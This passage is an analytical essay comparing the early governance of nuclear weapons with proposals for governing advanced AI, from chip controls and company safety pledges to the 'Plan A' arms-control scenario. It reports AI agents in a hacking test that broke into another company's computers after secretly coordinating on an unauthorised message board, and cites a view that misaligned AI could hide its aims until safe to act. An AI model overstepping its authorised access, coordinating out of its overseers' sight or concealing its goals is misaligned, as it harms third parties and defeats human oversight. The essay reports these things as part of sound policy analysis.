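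The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had worried Sakharov since the 1950s. He had calculated that the radioactive carbon from even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The treaty also made very large bombs hard to test, but neither side needed many more such tests. An American assessment in State Department records, written before the treaty, had found that the country's heavy warheads already performed almost as well as possible. The designs that still needed testing were light hydrogen warheads for missiles such as the submarine-launched Polaris, and engineers could test those underground. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before, and the Soviet arsenal grew more than sixfold between 1965 and 1985.

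## What the case can teach about governing AI and other new technologies

Officials, company heads and campaigners often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with the atomic bomb. Some use the comparison to argue for a new Manhattan Project, others to argue for international inspectors.

A historical lesson applies to a new case only if the mechanism behind it is present there too. Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium because whoever controls an input can control what others make from it, provided they have no other supply and no substitute. His plan did not meet the first condition, because low-grade ore is common and Soviet engineers found their own mines. Controlling AI through the specialised chips it runs on would depend on whether rivals could make or hide chips, and whether better software could do the same work with fewer of them.

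### The lessons that two studies draw

Ord and Zaidi and Dafoe both studied the early nuclear years with AI in mind. Ord, who mostly covers how scientists built the bomb, compares its history to a traveller's account of a nearby land. His main lessons are:

- Key ideas leak to rivals within about two months to two years, so work on safety cannot wait until the technology is nearly ready.
- Governments should ask the scientists who build a technology for advice on policy.
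- Teams lose years to simple errors that nobody rechecks, such as the German measurement of graphite.
- When anyone can act alone, the person most optimistic about the result tends to decide for everyone.
- A leading expert's dismissal of an idea is weak evidence against it.
- Ignorance of what a rival is doing can speed up a race.
- A single person can change the date of a new technology by a year or more.

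Zaidi and Dafoe cover the attempts to control the bomb, and they claim that:

- Radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances.
- People support or oppose international control for different reasons, and they change their minds.
- Hard-headed believers in national power may support it too. Their help can be crucial, but it is fickle.
- Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information.
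- Public opinion matters, but it is poorly informed and easy to manipulate.
- Technical experts can shape policy if they understand politics.
- Governments muddle through more than they plan.
- A workable agreement is hard to find even when both sides want one.
- Trying to cooperate carries risks of its own.
- Violent solutions, such as a preventive strike, can also gain support.

Muddle and shifting coalitions occur in most political disputes, so the lessons about them probably apply to AI and other new technologies but give little guidance. Other lessons depend on how the technology works and who owns it.

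### How AI differs from the bomb

Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe expected companies to push ahead whatever governments did. That prediction now looks too strong, because a government can stop a company quickly if it wants to. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

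Civilian use is a bigger obstacle. Baruch could propose international management of the nuclear industry because hardly anyone yet depended on it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. AI is widespread, and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements covering technologies with both traits. Proposals for limits therefore tend to target something narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict very large training runs and dangerous research but leave today's useful applications alone. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

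AI is also much easier to copy. After its spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union still needed reactors and a chemical plant to build one. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, needs only enough chips to run the model. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available models whose weights are secret.

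In 2021 the dangers of AI were harder to see than those of a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe described the accident risks as subtle and dependent on theory. The dangers have since become easier to describe. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. But the break-in was still a far weaker demonstration of danger than Hiroshima, which showed the whole world in a day what an atomic bomb did.

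Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. This difference matters more for ending a race than for starting one, since the United States built more than 30,000 warheads despite the plateau. Washington and Moscow could accept limits in 1972 partly because a few hundred more missiles would not have changed much, and a government might never feel that way about better AI.

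One difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI favours restraint. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI would be far more dangerous to its owners. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. In the toy example of the 1939 pledge, the drawbacks of an open race meant that leaders had to be more suspicious of each other before building was worthwhile. The risk of an accident at home would have the same effect. Leaders could therefore tolerate more doubt about each other, but only if they believed in that risk.

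### Radical proposals in a crisis

Zaidi and Dafoe say two conditions help a radical proposal become official policy: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a feeling that ordinary international politics has failed. Both conditions were present in 1946. AI meets the first, but no recent world war has discredited ordinary diplomacy.

Radical proposals have nevertheless reached the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, so it is much further from official policy than Baruch's speech was.

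Official backing did not achieve much in 1946 either. Many of the powerful people who supported international control did so only weakly and dropped it within months. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

Fear of the bomb also made preventive war a respectable idea. Several American generals favoured one against the Soviet Union, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, called for the United States to threaten one. If a frightening accident won support for controls on AI, it would probably also win support for attacks on rival countries' data centres.

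### Leaks and the time left for safety work

Some people have suggested building more powerful AI first and working out how to control it shortly before it becomes dangerous. Ord replies that a leading team would not have the time. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects the team's main ideas to reach rivals within two years, so any pause for safety would let them catch up.

His range is rough. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow about two months after the report was completed, but by his own dates the idea of making a bomb from plutonium took almost three years to get there. He also admits that only the Soviet Union spied this well, with help from sympathetic communists abroad. But his conclusion applies better to AI than to the bomb. Despite its spies, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb because it had to build the factories. If Raschka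 is right, an AI developer today can count on a lead of months over models that anyone can download, though companies may have stronger models they have not released.

Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. A capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer had to, so developers cannot count on finding each fault in testing and fixing it.

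More secrecy might lengthen the lead, but it can also heighten rivals' fears. Ord gives an example from 1943, when American scientists knew so little about the German project that they feared it might already be making radioactive poisons. They began theoretical work on such poisons, including how best to spread them, before deciding that a German attack was unlikely. Openness does not always calm a race, however. Ord thinks that if German leaders had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, they would very likely have expanded their own programme.

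### Experts and political skill

In the last three months of 1945, about thirty atomic scientists went to Washington to lobby for civilian control, and they had more influence than their numbers would suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe think experts are most useful when they learn how politics works and find allies. The diplomat George Kennan thought the scientists politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the scientists were unprepared for the spy scandal of early 1946 and for Baruch's appointment, and could do little about either.

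Political skill was not enough, though. Vannevar Bush knew how to deal with presidents, yet his plans for international control fared little better than Bohr's. A safer lesson is that experts will probably fail without political skill and may fail even with it.

Today's AI experts have better access to power in some ways. Rodriguez and Cox report that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which superintelligence ends in disaster. But many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that profit from it. Ord criticises Roosevelt's government for forbidding the bomb's scientists to discuss policy, and thinks it should have commissioned written advice that it could ignore. A government that wants such advice about AI also needs to protect employees who contradict their employers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists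 whistleblower protection as one way to check companies' claims.

### Company pledges and the electricity-only promise

Leading AI companies say they will hold back models that fail their safety tests. Like the hypothetical 1939 promise to use fission only for electricity, such a pledge allows nearly all the work that leads to the danger, and those who make it judge for themselves whether they have kept it. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but they can learn little about one that a company uses only internally. The hydrogen bomb pledge had a similar gap, since American aircraft could have detected a Soviet test but not the preparations for it.

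Companies do sometimes keep these pledges even when doing so hurts their business. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. But delaying one product is a mild test, and a company would find it much harder to hold back if it thought a rival was about to overtake it for good.

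Ord tells two stories that show why private safety tests need outside checks. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction that burned up the whole atmosphere. He and his colleagues calculated that it could not, and they were right, but secrecy kept anyone outside the project from checking their work. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release five megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion, which was three times as powerful as they expected. For a risk as grave as the one Teller raised, Ord thinks one team should have argued against going ahead and another should have repeated the analysis independently. Like the bomb scientists, AI companies that test their own models want a favourable answer, and few outsiders can check it.

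Outsiders can already check some simpler claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found inconsistencies. Satellites can show how fast a building is going up, but not what the computers inside are doing.

Human gene editing shows that a norm without inspectors can survive a breach. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. One man had broken the norm, as Ord's lesson about acting alone would suggest. But scientists widely condemned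 him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and there was no rush to copy him. Edited babies gave no country an advantage over its rivals. After the German gas attack at Ypres in 1915, by contrast, Britain and France copied the weapon because they thought they would lose by holding back. Companies and governments that fear falling behind in AI are closer to the position of Britain and France.

### Critics and defenders of the comparison

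Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can itself encourage a race. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 that the United States start "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The history gives little support for that plan, because the Americans were racing a German programme that had already given up on industrial production, and their success set off a Soviet programme.

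Gibbons still thinks the comparison rightly draws attention to the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. But she also quotes two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs*, who argue that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. A government guards its warheads, while a company that releases a model gives it to strangers. An arms control agreement for AI would therefore have to work before release, which is why so many proposals concentrate on training.

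Kokotajlo is more hopeful about what the nuclear case shows. He sees the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. The treaty is weak evidence for early limits, though, because it came 23 years after the first bomb and let the United States keep its arsenal. He also compares the cooperation he wants to the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, in which officials worked together every day although their governments distrusted each other. But the allies had a common enemy, and Roosevelt and Churchill still hid the bomb from Stalin.

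The naval treaty of 1922 and the test ban of 1963 are better evidence that rivals can limit a weapon. Neither depended on trust or inspectors, because battleships and large explosions are hard to hide. An AI agreement would have a similar advantage if training dangerous systems required huge data centres, but not if a few hidden racks of chips were enough.

### Plan A

The most detailed current proposal relies on those data centres. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and put off superintelligence until 2040. The project calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. It faces the same problems as the American plan of 1946:

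| Problem | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Plan A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material to control | Uranium and thorium | AI chips |
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority | Existing companies, each under its own government |
| Checking | Surveys, licences and the authority's own staff | Chip records, and auditors and monitoring devices in data centres |
| Order of concessions | Soviet secrets early, American bombs last | Both countries open their data centres and raise limits together |
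| If the agreement collapses | Plants stand in several countries | Data centres built since the deal are destroyed |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. According to the United Nations, a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes how the two governments would then use sales records to find existing chips, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could check compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

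The AI Futures Project expects the search to find 98.5 per cent of chips and assumes that each side will hide the rest. A secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips has about one sixty-seventh of its computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every two years. After twelve years, six halvings would have cut the requirement to one sixty-fourth, so the secret project could do about what all the country's chips could do at the start. If each halving took one year, this would take about six years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden effort would take more than a decade to become decisive.

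Better algorithms could therefore substitute for chips and defeat controls on them, as low-grade ore defeated Groves. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would make it a crime to spread such ideas. Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms, but it also requires companies to publish how they train their models. Publication makes unsafe work easier to spot. It also leaves auditors fewer secrets to discover, which reduces the trade-off between transparency and security, but it gives any hidden project the latest methods.

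Plan A handles the order of concessions more fairly than Baruch did. Both governments would raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. By then the world would have far more chips, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be faster than the one it had stopped. The project proposes destroying the data centres built since the signing, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". That would protect both sides only if each was sure that the other's new data centres would be destroyed.

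The plan's agreement also wouldn't have to last as long as one for permanent nuclear disarmament. Alexander points out that New START has expired and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, so Plan A aims to finish its main work within a decade or two. Its agreement could succeed even if it eventually collapsed, whereas a nuclear agreement that lasted ten years might only have delayed the arms race.

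Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Like Stimson in 1945, he wants the leading country to make the first concession, but Stimson could not have claimed that an American halt would slow the Soviet bomb.

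Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better verification doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much power each side ends up with. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse those terms. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Truman and Stalin faced much the same problem, and no inspection system could have solved it.

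Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. That day, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".
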